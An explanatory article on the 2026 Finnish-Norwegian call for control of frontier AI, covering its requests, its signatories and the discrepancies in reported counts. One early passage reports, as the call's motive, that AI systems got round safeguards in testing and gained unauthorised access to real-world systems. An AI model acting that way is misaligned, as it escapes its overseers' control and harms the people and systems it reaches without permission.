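# Who signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, September 2026

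## What is the call, and who started it?

"A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is a legally non-binding statement on artificial intelligence by political leaders. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched it on Monday 21 September 2026, to coincide with the UN General Assembly's high-level week, when national leaders speak in New York each year. The English text on Stubb's official site is about 240 words long (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The signatories ask AI companies to test their models before release, governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore a new international institution for AI. On launch day the call had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission (the executive body of the European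 Union), and leaders of other countries could still sign.

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. The signatories use the term without defining it. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish-language announcement from Stubb's office, refers to the very most advanced AI models, and Støre uses much the same phrase in Norwegian. Neither phrase specifies which models count, and specialists have not agreed on this either. In a commentary on the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted that the field had no consensus on how a "frontier" model differs from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one. A company whose best model is half a year behind the leaders could not tell from the call whether it was included.

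### The text and its three requests

The signatories write that AI could benefit people's lives, science and their economies, but that it also poses "serious risks to safety and security". They are worried because capable AI systems had recently got round safeguards in testing, exploited vulnerabilities and gained access to real-world systems without permission, and because leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace anyone's ability to manage the risks. They conclude that industry, governments and society must act now, but without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

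The requests rest on the principle that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The signatories also say that developers and users must comply with international law. They don't specify how much oversight is enough or which decisions it should cover, so a government that allows AI systems a fair amount of freedom could endorse the principle as easily as a strict one. They also welcome "recently launched initiatives" on frontier technologies but don't name any.

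The most concrete request is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, meaning procedures that outsiders can inspect for finding and handling dangers. The protocols should include mandatory testing before a model goes into use and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. Access matters because an evaluator who can only type questions into a finished product learns far less than one who can study the model with its safeguards switched off, and the company usually decides how much access an outsider gets.

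"Mandatory" is harder to interpret. A test is mandatory when someone other than the company can insist on it, but the signatories address this request to the companies themselves and do not mention legislation. Støre went further than the call, which does not mention stopping, when he summarised it for the Norwegian news agency NTB in a report published by Digi.no as *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). He said companies need internal controls, internal inspection and the ability to stop, and to give warning, when a development may be dangerous.

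The call asks governments and regional organisations such as the EU to develop and coordinate common standards and to be more open with one another, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks them to make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and evaluations they can trust. Few states can examine a frontier model with their own staff, so shared evaluation is probably the practical part of the call for most governments. It would let them learn what a model can do without taking the developer's word for it.

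The largest idea in the text comes with its most cautious verb. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution, for which the signatories list three functions:

- It would set standards.
- It would "enable verification", which means making it possible to check whether companies or states keep to the standards. The signatories do not say that the institution would do the checking itself.
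- It would "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of AI ability which, once reached, triggers an agreed response. One could imagine a threshold at the point where a model can carry out, alone, a cyberattack that used to take a team of experts.

If a model passes a threshold, the agreed response is a meeting of states. It has yet to be decided who would set the thresholds, who would measure whether a model had passed one, and what the states could decide when they met. The description does not give the institution power to license a model, halt its training or fine its maker.

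NTB's summary misstates this last function. In that summary, which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) reproduced for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, the institution summons states that cross the set limits. In the English text, states meet because an AI model reaches a certain level of ability. A reader of the Norwegian summary would picture something close to a tribunal, while the signatories describe something closer to an emergency meeting. Stubb's paraphrase is also firmer than the text. In the announcement from the President of the Republic of Finland, he leaves out the word "explore" and encourages UN members to act so that such international bodies exist.

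Støre compares AI to nuclear technology, which can supply power but can also be a dangerous weapon. He told NTB that this danger is why the world has the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose routines and controls make the technology safer. The comparison shows what the call aims for, but its proposal is more limited. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites under binding agreements with the states concerned, while the call only proposes exploring a body that would make checks possible. When NTB asked who should take the matter forward, Støre would not choose between the UN and a more regional arrangement, but he mentioned that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that includes the United States, was working on ideas under French leadership.

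### The warnings of September 2026

Støre said he was moved because the people building the technology had begun to warn about it. In the second week of September Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill every human being, and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had also issued warnings.

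In an NTB interview on 16 September, published by Digi.no as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre said he found it very thought-provoking that the heads of three of the largest American AI companies were warning about developments in their own firms. He said the authorities would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they produced. He was in close contact with colleagues abroad about a political response and expected to raise the subject at the UN the following week.

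On 15 September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) relayed a report that the AI companies had been discussing a new safety body in private while their leaders called in public for slower development. This fits poorly with the comparison to arms companies, since few people would leave the oversight of weapons to a body that the manufacturers had designed. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quote Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, on launch day, when an NRK interviewer asked him what an appeal would change. He more or less conceded the point, then said that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means available, because a few companies in a few countries are doing the most advanced research.

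As a further reason, Stubb's office said that UN Secretary-General António Guterres counts uncontrolled AI among three existential risks now facing humanity, along with the climate crisis and the inequality crisis. Guterres seems to use "existential" more loosely than Hubinger would, since his list includes inequality and Hubinger was writing about the death of everyone. But for leaders about to address the General Assembly, the Secretary-General's words gave the subject a standing that a researcher's post on X could not.

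In the warnings behind the call, the AI workers wanted development to slow down, and so did the heads of the companies, at least in public. The signatories of the call ask for tests, standards and an institution, but not for a pause or a slower pace. It is less clear whether the call's two initiators oppose a slowdown, partly because the translations of Stubb's launch-day remarks differ. In the Norwegian version, he says that people can compete, cooperate or slow the development down, and that he prefers cooperation. In the Finnish version, the last option is to withdraw (*vetäytyä*), and rejecting withdrawal is not the same as rejecting a slowdown. Støre says in the same Finnish announcement that development of the most advanced models must go at a speed at which humans keep control, which leaves room for a slower pace if control requires one.

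### A dinner in Rovaniemi and a week of telephone calls

The idea of a joint appeal came up about a week before the launch, at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland. NTB reported in Digi.no's launch-day story that the dinner was about the Arctic and that Støre and Stubb agreed there to front the appeal. The occasion was almost certainly the European Arctic Summit of 13 and 14 September. Nilsen (2026), in *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks*, reported beforehand that EU leaders had invited Støre to the summit although Norway is not an EU member. NTB credits neither man alone with the idea. In his interview about the warnings two or three days after the dinner, Støre mentioned the contact with foreign colleagues but no joint text.

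A hectic week of phone calls followed, to countries "in the east, west, south and north", as NTB put it. The aim was to collect as much support as possible during the high-level week, and the launch came partway through, so the 22 names were only the first batch. By then the callers had won over the leaders of several EU countries, of the European Commission, and of countries outside Europe, including Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. On Sunday 20 September, Støre was on his way to Canada to discuss the matter with Prime Minister Mark Carney, whose name was on the list published the next day.

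Støre also spoke to Guterres shortly before the launch. Støre told NTB that the Secretary-General welcomed the initiative and would probably make it one of the important points of his speech to the General Assembly. This account deserves a little caution because it is Støre's report of a private conversation, given on the day he was promoting the call.

A week is very little time to agree a text with 20 governments, and the haste probably explains some of what the text lacks, such as a definition of frontier AI, a numerical threshold, or a deadline for action. Leaders can approve 240 general words by telephone. If Støre and Stubb had proposed a design for the institution, ministries would have wanted months to review it, and the high-level week would have passed.

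The two men appeared together at a think tank on the evening of the launch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway* (2026). CNN host Fareed Zakaria chaired the conversation, and CNN broadcast highlights the following Sunday.

### Why some reports call it Finnish and others Norwegian

There is some basis for both descriptions. People who look up the English text will probably find it on the website of Finland's president, which also has Finnish and Swedish versions, and may reasonably take the call for a Finnish one. The order of the names suggests a Norwegian one, since Støre is listed ahead of Stubb and Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo. The other 19 names follow in nearly alphabetical order by country, so whoever drew up the list evidently put the initiators first, with the Norwegian before the Finns.

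Some news headlines linked the call to a single country or leader. NTB's launch story ran in Digi.no under a headline about Norway taking the initiative, although its first sentence names both leaders. A week later, NRK's *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) called it "Støre's" AI appeal. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) led with the Dutch government, whose prime minister, Rob Jetten, was one of the signatories. From a headline like that, readers can easily assume that the government that published a copy of the text also started the initiative.

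Both governments have presented the call as joint from the start, though each names its own leader first. Stubb's office announced it as a joint appeal by Stubb and Støre, and Støre's office issued a press release the same day quoting both men. The Norwegian government also posted a copy of the text on its website. On 28 October, the Office of the Prime Minister of Norway published a joint statement by Stubb and Støre on how to follow up the call.

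## Who signed on 21 September 2026?

Eleven prime ministers, one chancellor, six presidents, three foreign ministers and the President of the European Commission had signed the call when it came out. The list below comes from the English page of the President of the Republic of Finland and keeps its order.

| Name | Office | Country or body |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Gahr Støre | Prime Minister | Norway |
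| Alexander Stubb | President | Finland |
| Petteri Orpo | Prime Minister | Finland |
| Anthony Albanese | Prime Minister | Australia |
| Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani | Minister of Foreign Affairs | Bahrain |
| Mark Carney | Prime Minister | Canada |
| Mette Frederiksen | Prime Minister | Denmark |
| Kristen Michal | Prime Minister | Estonia |
| Ursula von der Leyen | President | European Commission |
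| Friedrich Merz | Federal Chancellor | Germany |
| Kristrún Frostadóttir | Prime Minister | Iceland |
| Micheál Martin | Prime Minister | Ireland |
| Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | President | Kazakhstan |
| William Ruto | President | Kenya |
| Edgars Rinkēvičs | President | Latvia |
| Maia Sandu | President | Moldova |
| Rob Jetten | Prime Minister | Netherlands |
| Lawrence Wong | Prime Minister | Singapore |
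| Pedro Sánchez | Prime Minister | Spain |
| Cyril Ramaphosa | President | South Africa |
| Hakan Fidan | Minister of Foreign Affairs | Türkiye |
| Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Deputy Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs | United Arab Emirates |

NRK published the same 22 names that afternoon. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen credit their list to the Norwegian prime minister's office, and it matches the Finnish one on every name and office. Both lists are in the same order, alphabetical by country except that Spain comes before South Africa. NRK published its story at 17:49 Norwegian time and updated it at 18:16. Stubb's office posted its page in between, at 17:54.

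So the Norwegian and Finnish governments were almost certainly working from one master list, and there is no reason to doubt who was on it at launch. The match is weaker evidence that the other 18 countries agreed to the text, because both copies come from the two governments that collected the names. To prove that Kazakhstan's president agreed, for example, a reader would need to find a statement from Kazakhstan.

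The reported number of signatories rose after 21 September. Stanciuc wrote of 21 countries the next day, and by 2 November the Slovak news site Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) put the figure at about 30.

### Prime ministers, presidents and three foreign ministers

Twelve of the signatories are prime ministers or the equivalent, and run their country's government from day to day. The English list does not reflect some differences in their titles. Martin is Ireland's Taoiseach, and Sánchez is formally President of the Government, which can confuse readers of Spanish reports because Spain's head of state is a king.

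The six presidents have much less in common. Ruto and Ramaphosa are both head of state and head of government, because Kenya and South Africa have no separate prime minister in charge of the cabinet. If they are counted with the prime ministers, 14 of the 22 signatories lead a national government. Tokayev has a prime minister under him, but the president holds the most power in Kazakhstan. Stubb, Sandu and Rinkēvičs each share executive power with a prime minister who answers to parliament, and Rinkēvičs has the least power of the three over daily policy.

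The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Bahrain's minister, Al Zayani, was previously secretary-general of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies. Türkiye's minister, Fidan, ran the country's intelligence service for over a decade. The UAE's minister, Abdullah bin Zayed, is also a deputy prime minister and a brother of the president, so he is closer to the top of his state than his ministerial title suggests. In all three countries, someone more senior could have signed. The announcement from Stubb's office refers to all 22 as leaders (*johtajat*), though the word fits a foreign minister only loosely. Whether a minister's signature counts for less than a president's depends on what signing commits a government to.

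### Mostly European, with a northern core

Eight of the 20 countries that signed at launch belong to the European Union: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Norway, Iceland and Moldova are in Europe but not in the EU. Türkiye and Kazakhstan lie between Europe and Asia, and Bahrain and the UAE are in the Gulf. Kenya and South Africa are the only signatories from Africa, Australia and Singapore the only ones from the Asia-Pacific, and Canada the only one from the Americas.

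Thirteen of the 22 names are European, counting von der Leyen and both Finns but not Fidan. The initiators had the most success among their neighbours. Norway and Finland belong to an informal group of eight Nordic and Baltic states, and all but Sweden and Lithuania were on the list. Governments in the group consult one another constantly, and Støre and Stubb could phone their leaders directly. Given that they had about a week, the support from Kenya, Kazakhstan and Bahrain is more surprising than that from Denmark and Iceland.

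The 20 countries are too varied in their alliances to be called a Western bloc. Only eleven are members of NATO. South Africa and the UAE belong to BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, and Kazakhstan has a mutual defence treaty with Russia. The leaders of Estonia and Kazakhstan could both sign the call only if it avoided most of what divides them, which is another likely reason why it is so general.

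Canada and Germany are the only G7 members among the signatory countries. The five in the G20, a forum of 19 large economies plus the European Union and the African Union, are Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Spain attends G20 summits as a permanent guest. The EU takes part in both groups in its own right, so von der Leyen attends the summits of both. A few signatories could therefore raise the call in each forum, but they are far from a majority in either.

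### Six per cent of the people, 15 per cent of the output

The sum below gives the signatories' share of the world's population and economy. It counts each of the 20 countries once, although Finland has two signatures, and leaves out the European Commission because the Commission has no population or economy apart from that of the EU's members.

The output figures come from the World Bank's *Gross domestic product 2023*, which ranks economies by that year's GDP in dollars at market exchange rates. The population figures come from Worldometer's *population by country*, which uses United Nations estimates for 2026. It lists India with 1,477 million people, or 17.79 per cent of the world's population, which implies a world total of about 8,300 million. The population figures for the groups are approximate.

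| Group | Output of each country in 2023 (billions of US dollars) | Group output | People in 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members | Germany 4,456; Spain 1,581; Netherlands 1,118; Ireland 546; Denmark 404; Finland 300; Latvia 44; Estonia 41 | 8,489 | 170 |
| Other European countries | Norway 486; Iceland 31; Moldova 17 | 533 | 9 |
| Türkiye and Kazakhstan | Türkiye 1,108; Kazakhstan 261 | 1,369 | 109 |
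| Gulf | UAE 504; Bahrain 43 | 547 | 13 |
| Africa | South Africa 378; Kenya 107 | 485 | 124 |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia 1,724; Singapore 501 | 2,225 | 33 |
| North America | Canada 2,140 | 2,140 | 40 |
| **All 20 countries** | | **15,790** | **498** |
| **World** | | **105,435** | **8,300** |
| **Share of the world** | | **15.0%** | **6.0%** |

(Some rows differ by one from the sum of their parts because of rounding. Before rounding, the output of the 20 countries is 15,789,745 million dollars out of 105,435,040 million.)

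The 20 countries therefore have about half a billion people and produce a little less than China. The output figures are from 2023, three years before the call. Growth and exchange rates have since changed the dollar value of every economy in the table, but they have probably not moved the combined share by more than a percentage point. The choice of exchange rate matters more. Türkiye, Kenya and South Africa would all look larger if the figures were adjusted for what money buys locally. Ireland's figure overstates what the Irish earn, because foreign technology and drug companies book large profits there.

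A few countries dominate both totals. Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain account for 63 per cent of the group's output, and without Germany the group's share of world output would drop from 15 per cent to under 11. Latvia, Bahrain, Estonia, Iceland and Moldova are a quarter of the countries but produce about 1 per cent of the group's output. The twenty countries make up about a tenth of the UN's 193 members, but the number of countries is a poor guide to their share of the world economy.

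On average the signatory countries are rich, with about two and a half times the world's output per person. The signatories do not want AI to widen the gap between countries, and that gap is already very large among the signatories themselves. In 2023 Norway, with fewer than 6 million people, produced almost exactly as much as Kenya and South Africa together, which had well over 100 million.

How one counts the Commission can change the result a great deal. If von der Leyen's name stood for the whole EU, the count would also include the other 19 member states, among them France, Italy and Poland. Combined output would rise to 25,650 billion dollars, or 24 per cent of the world total, and the share of world population to a little over 9 per cent. Adding the EU's full output to that of the 20 countries would give 32 per cent of world output, but only by counting the eight EU signatory countries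 twice.

The lower figure is fairer because von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission. The leaders of those 19 countries were free to sign for themselves, but none had done so by 21 September. The eight member states on the list make up 46 per cent of the EU's economy, and Germany accounts for just over half of that share.

### Why Finland has two names on the list

Finland is the only country with two signatories, its president and its prime minister. The Finnish president's Finnish-language announcement mentions them separately but gives no reason for including both. It quotes Stubb and Støre and refers to Orpo only as prime minister.

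The Finnish constitution offers a good explanation. Under section 93, the president directs foreign policy "in co-operation with the Government", while the government prepares Finland's position on decisions made in the European Union. In most countries one person can speak for the state on both. In Finland the president is naturally the one to address the United Nations, and the prime minister attends EU summits.

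This division came out of a dispute in the 2000s, when Finnish presidents and prime ministers used to attend EU summits together. The argument over who belonged there became known as the plate dispute, after the number of places to be laid at dinner. A constitutional amendment that took effect in 2012 settled it in the prime minister's favour. Under section 66, the prime minister now represents Finland in the European Council, where EU leaders meet.

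The call covers responsibilities of both the president and the government. Exploring a new institution at the UN is foreign policy of the kind the president leads. Coordinating standards involves the EU, which has its own AI law, and EU matters fall to Orpo's government. The government would also have to propose any Finnish legislation and fund any Finnish testing body. If Stubb had signed alone, a Finnish reader could have asked whether the government agreed, and Orpo's signature shows that it does. This explanation is an inference from the constitution, but it fits the text of the call well, and it would have been odd for one of the two initiating countries to leave its government's position unclear.

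Norway has one signatory because its head of state is a king who takes no part in politics, and Støre's government is responsible for both foreign and European policy. The second Finnish signature is not a measure of how strongly Finland supports the call compared with other countries.

### Why presidents signed for Latvia and Moldova

Latvia and Moldova also have both a president and a prime minister, but only their presidents signed. Neither the Finnish nor the Norwegian government has given a reason, so the explanation that follows is an interpretation based on the two offices.

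Latvia's parliament elects the president, who has little say in domestic policy. But Article 41 of the Latvian constitution makes the president the state's representative in international relations, and the president usually gives Latvia's speech at the UN General Assembly. Unusually for a president, Rinkēvičs had also been foreign minister for almost twelve years before he took office in 2023. He was an obvious person to ring for two callers who wanted a Latvian signatory before the high-level week ended. The timing may also have favoured asking the president, since Latvia was due to elect a new parliament on 3 October, twelve days after the launch, and a prime minister near the end of a term is busy with other matters.

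Constitutional rules alone cannot explain the choice of signatory. Estonia's constitution also has the president represent the country abroad, yet its prime minister, Kristen Michal, signed. Personal contacts, travel plans and who could be reached may well have decided the matter in both capitals.

The case for the president is stronger in Moldova. Voters elect the president directly, and the constitution lets the president negotiate and conclude treaties for the country, subject to parliament's ratification. Sandu has also been the public face of Moldova's bid to join the EU since she took office in 2020, and most European leaders know her far better than they know her prime minister.

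## Why did reports count 20, 21 or 22, and who joined later?

Reporters gave different totals partly because some counted people and others counted countries, and partly because more governments signed within days of the launch. The launch list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Four days later the Norwegian government's copy covered 26 countries, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) on the Turkish-language news site Perspektif. The table gives the best figure for each date, excluding the Commission.

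| Date in 2026 | Signatory countries | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 20 | The Finnish and Norwegian governments' lists agree |
| 22 September | 20, or possibly 21 | Two reports had 21, but neither is known to have named a newcomer |
| 23 September | At least 21 | France signed |
| 24 September | Probably 24 | A news site's list had four new countries; the figure assumes that none had left |
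| 25 September | 26 | The Norwegian government's list |
| 2 November | About 30 | A news agency's round figure |

### Twenty-two names, 21 national signatories, 20 countries

Of the 22 people on the launch list, Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission and the other 21 signed for 20 countries. Stubb and Orpo both signed for Finland, whose constitution divides foreign and European policy between them.

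The Finnish-language announcement from the President of the Republic of Finland refers to "22 leaders from 20 countries" (*22 johtajaa 20 maasta*). Strictly, that is one leader too many, because only 21 of them signed for a country. Stubb's office evidently counted von der Leyen as a leader but did not count the Commission as a country. The phrase is correct by nationality, since von der Leyen is German and Germany was already on the list. The office probably didn't have that in mind, because its next sentence lists the Commission among the countries, between Ireland and Germany.

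The countries in that sentence are easy to miscount. It has 19 entries besides Finland and Norway, so a quick count gives 21 countries. The office wrote that 22 leaders had joined "so far" and that the countries were those on board at the time of publication.

The total also depends on who counts as a "leader". Three of the 22 are foreign ministers. Counting only presidents and heads of government, and leaving out the Commission, gives 18 people from 17 countries. None of the published counts seems to have used that definition.

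News agencies mostly rounded the count. An AFP story published in The Jakarta Post as *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) referred to leaders of "more than 20 countries", though there were exactly 20 countries and more than 20 leaders. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, from a French trade publication, made the same small mistake on 23 September and added the Commission's president separately. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) correctly counted "over 20 leaders" instead of countries.

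Al Jazeera correctly counted 20 countries. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) relayed its report on 22 September as "Twenty countries and the European Union", but von der Leyen signed only for the Commission. Taking her signature to cover every member state would give 39 countries. Perspektif warns against this reading, and some member states clearly did not share it, because they added their own names after hers.

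### Where the figure of 21 came from

The figure of 21 appeared on 22 September, the day the Dutch government put its own copy of the call online. Stanciuc, who worked from that copy, reported leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) gave the same number a few hours earlier. It called the group a coalition "including the Netherlands", so it may well have used the Dutch version too.

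Whoever counted 21 countries may have taken the Commission off the 22 names and forgotten that two of the remaining names belonged to Finland. Another country may also have signed overnight, in which case the Dutch list had 23 names and 21 was correct.

A double count of Finland is more likely than a new signatory. Stanciuc mentions ten people on the Dutch list by name or office, and all ten were signatories at launch. She does not mention a newcomer, though one who had joined overnight would have been worth mentioning. AFP was also already reporting "more than 20 countries" in a story that the Jakarta Post put online less than nine hours after Stubb's office posted the call. A government could have joined in that time, but it is more likely that journalists were miscounting Finland from the first evening.

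Some evidence does point to a new signatory, though. Stanciuc noticed that Finland's president and prime minister were both on the list, directly after Støre, so she had the information to avoid the mistake. At least four countries signed between the launch and 24 September. The exact date is known for only one, so any of the others could have signed by Tuesday morning.

The Hague Insider's headline has 21 countries "at" the General Assembly, but its web address has 22 countries "ahead of" it. Web addresses often preserve the first version of a headline, so an editor probably changed both details. The change from 22 to 21 looks like the editor took the Commission out of the total. But the original 22 could have been either the 22 names on the launch list or 21 countries plus the Commission, so the address doesn't help to choose between the two explanations.

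Finding 22 names in the Dutch copy would mean there was a double count, while 23 would mean someone new had joined. Either way, 21 people signed for a country on launch day.

### Two kinds of 22

"22 leaders" is correct for 21 September. "22 countries" is not, but it turned up in at least two forms.

The count of 22 probably came from counting signatories' names as countries. The German newspaper Die Welt published an interview in which Stubb discussed the dangers of AI. Perspektif links to the article, whose web address refers to Germany and 21 other countries. The Hague Insider's first headline seems to have had the same total.

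The second count of 22 came from a different list. On 24 September the Japanese news site Gigazine counted 22 countries and the Commission. Its list added Austria, France, Luxembourg and Romania to the 20 countries named at Monday's launch, and left out Bahrain and Denmark. The total matched the number of names at launch by coincidence.

The summary of Eriksen's NRK story on 28 September refers to Støre "and 22 others", implying 23 leaders, while the text gives a total of 22. The total of 22 was correct on launch day, but both figures were out of date by the 28th.

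The published counts, in order of date, compare as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | How it compares with the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | President of the Republic of Finland | 22 leaders from 20 countries | Right, if von der Leyen is a leader without a country |
| 21 September, New York time | AFP, in The Jakarta Post | Leaders of more than 20 countries | Right for people; there were exactly 20 countries |
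| 22 September | Al Jazeera, in Pajhwok Afghan News | Twenty countries and the European Union | Right for countries; only the Commission signed for the EU |
| 22 September | The Hague Insider | 21 countries in the headline, 22 in the web address | Probably counts Finland twice |
| 22 September | Stanciuc | 21 countries and the Commission | Probably counts Finland twice |
| 23 September | Hindustan Times | Over 20 leaders | Right |
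| 23 September | Le Monde Informatique | More than 20 countries and the Commission's president | Wrong for the launch, right once France had signed |
| 24 September | Gigazine | 22 countries and the Commission | A later list, without Bahrain and Denmark |
| By 25 September | Die Welt, linked by Perspektif | Germany and 21 other countries | Probably takes 22 names for 22 countries |
| 25 September | Perspektif | 26 countries and the Commission's president | The Norwegian government's list at that time |
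| 28 September | Eriksen | 22 leaders in the text, Støre and 22 others in the summary | The text fits the launch list |
| 2 November | Teraz.sk | About 30 countries | A round figure without a list of names |

### France signed two days late

France endorsed the call on Wednesday 23 September, according to Perspektif. Until then it had been the most conspicuous absentee in Europe, and Le Monde Informatique ran a headline about its absence on the day it signed. Le Monde Informatique wrote that France had not signed "for now" and that a missing signature did not mean opposition. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister responsible for AI, had not commented. The article also put the number of countries at more than 20, which became correct only when France signed.

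Before it signed, the French government was already working with some of those behind the call. The Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Støre texted Mark Carney to ask him to join a plan for regulating AI. Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron on St. Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. The article presents Canada, France and Norway as an emerging alliance.

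It is unclear why France did not sign on the Monday. It may not have wanted to be one name among 22 when it had its own event on Wednesday. Zeff and colleagues report that Macron's government had called on the UN Security Council to focus on AI and security, and the Council was apparently due to take up the subject on 23 September, the day France signed. France was also leading the G7's work on AI. It is just as possible that the week of phone calls was too short for the French president's office to approve a text it did not write.

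France was a major addition to the signatory countries. It became the third G7 member among them, after Canada and Germany, and its economy is larger than that of any launch country except Germany. It is also home to Mistral, which Eriksen's article describes as Europe's leading AI company, though a fraction of the size of the American giants.

The four new countries on the list by 24 September are all members of the EU, and they raised the number of EU signatory countries from eight to twelve out of 27. On the World Bank's figures for 2023, the four together produced about 4 trillion dollars, three quarters of it in France. If none of the launch countries left, the newcomers raised the signatory countries' share of world output from 15 per cent to just under 19, and their share of the EU's economy from 46 per cent to about 68. The list already leaned towards Europe, and the newcomers did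 little to balance it.

### The Norwegian list grew to 26 countries

The latest official list with a known date is the PDF that Perspektif consulted on the Norwegian government's website for its article of 25 September. It listed representatives of 26 countries, as well as von der Leyen. Those countries are about 13 per cent of the UN's 193 members, compared with 10 per cent at launch.

On launch day, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's article had listed 22 names and linked to a file at the same address. On 25 September, the file at that address listed six more countries than the article, so the Norwegian government must have replaced the file without changing its address.

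This keeps old links up to date, but each new version overwrites the record of who had signed before. The launch list is on the English page of the President of the Republic of Finland, which is dated 21 September and names the 22 original signatories. The Norwegian file is better for finding later signatories.

What is known about the countries that joined after the launch is this:

- France joined on 23 September.
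- Austria, Luxembourg and Romania joined by 24 September.
- At least two more countries joined by 25 September.

The last line is calculated from the other counts. Twenty launch countries and the four named newcomers make 24, so at least two more were needed to reach 26. Perspektif reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Italy and Poland were not on the list, which rules them out. Two is a minimum because the calculation assumes that all 20 launch countries were still on the list. If Bahrain and Denmark had left, four more countries would have been needed.

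### Did Bahrain and Denmark leave?

Both countries were on the launch list, but neither was among the 22 countries Gigazine listed three days later. Gigazine's list is the only reason to question whether they remained signatories. They may have withdrawn, the Norwegian government may have removed them for some other reason, or someone may have left them out while copying the list.

A copying error is the most plausible of these explanations, at least for Denmark. Perspektif looked at the official list a day after Gigazine's article and named the absentees it found notable, including three large European countries but not Denmark. If an EU member had signed on Monday and dropped off the list by Friday, Perspektif would probably have mentioned it ahead of Italy or Poland, which had never signed.

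The numbers also slightly favor the explanation that Gigazine missed two countries. If it did, the official list stood at 24 on 24 September and gained two by the next day. If the two countries had left, the list stood at 22 and gained four in a day. That is possible during the high-level week, when many leaders are in the same building, but countries would have had to sign faster than they did in the first three days.

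It is also hard to see why either country would have withdrawn. The call is non-binding, so Denmark had little to gain by leaving and would have had to explain itself to Norway, Finland and Iceland. A single copying error would explain both gaps, whereas two withdrawals within three days would need separate reasons, because Denmark and Bahrain have little in common in foreign policy.

Eriksen's article of 28 September is weaker evidence than it first appears. It names Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, among the signatories and reprints a list with both countries on it, but that list is the one from launch day, without Austria. The article does suggest that NRK had not heard of a Danish withdrawal, since one would have been useful material for a story about criticism of the call.

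This evidence doesn't prove that either country remained a signatory, and it is weaker for Bahrain, whose departure would have attracted less attention in Europe. Calling either a former signatory would require a later official list that omits it or a statement from its government. Until then, both count as countries that signed at launch and are not known to have withdrawn.

### About 30 countries by November

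The figure of about 30 that Teraz.sk published on 2 November came from the Slovak news agency TASR. The agency named Norway, Canada and South Africa and referred to several EU members, but gave no full list. Its story was about Norway asking the EU to focus on concrete results in AI, so the number may have come from a Norwegian official.

If "about 30" is an accurate count of countries, about four joined in the five and a half weeks after 25 September, compared with six in the first four days. A slowdown would make sense, since the high-level week had ended and the leaders had gone home. But the list may hardly have grown at all. If Finland still had two signatories and each new country had one, the Norwegian list of 25 September had 28 names: 26 countries, Finland's second name and von der Leyen. Someone could have rounded 28 to "about 30" and mistakenly reported the names as countries.

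As of 25 September 2026, the latest available figure based on an official list is 26 countries and the European Commission.

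## What does a signature commit a government to?

The call is a political declaration, a joint statement of intentions that does not legally bind the governments that signed it. A government that signed it and then did nothing would not break international law, though it might face some embarrassment.

A treaty is different because the states that conclude it intend international law to govern it. It still binds a state after a change of government, and the other parties can hold the state responsible if it breaches the treaty. Signing is often only the first step, since many constitutions require parliament to approve a treaty before the state ratifies it. Treaties therefore usually contain clauses on when they take effect and how a state can leave. The call has no such clauses. Its last line, in the version published by the President of Finland, invites leaders of other countries to give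 their "endorsement", where a treaty would set out how other states could join.

### Calling, welcoming and exploring

The wording of a document helps decide whether it is a treaty, whatever the document is called. The signatories of the call "welcome" recent initiatives and "call for" action by companies, governments and UN member states. They ask UN members only to "explore creating" an institution, and a state could do that and still decide against it. The call never uses "shall", the usual verb for a duty in English treaty texts.

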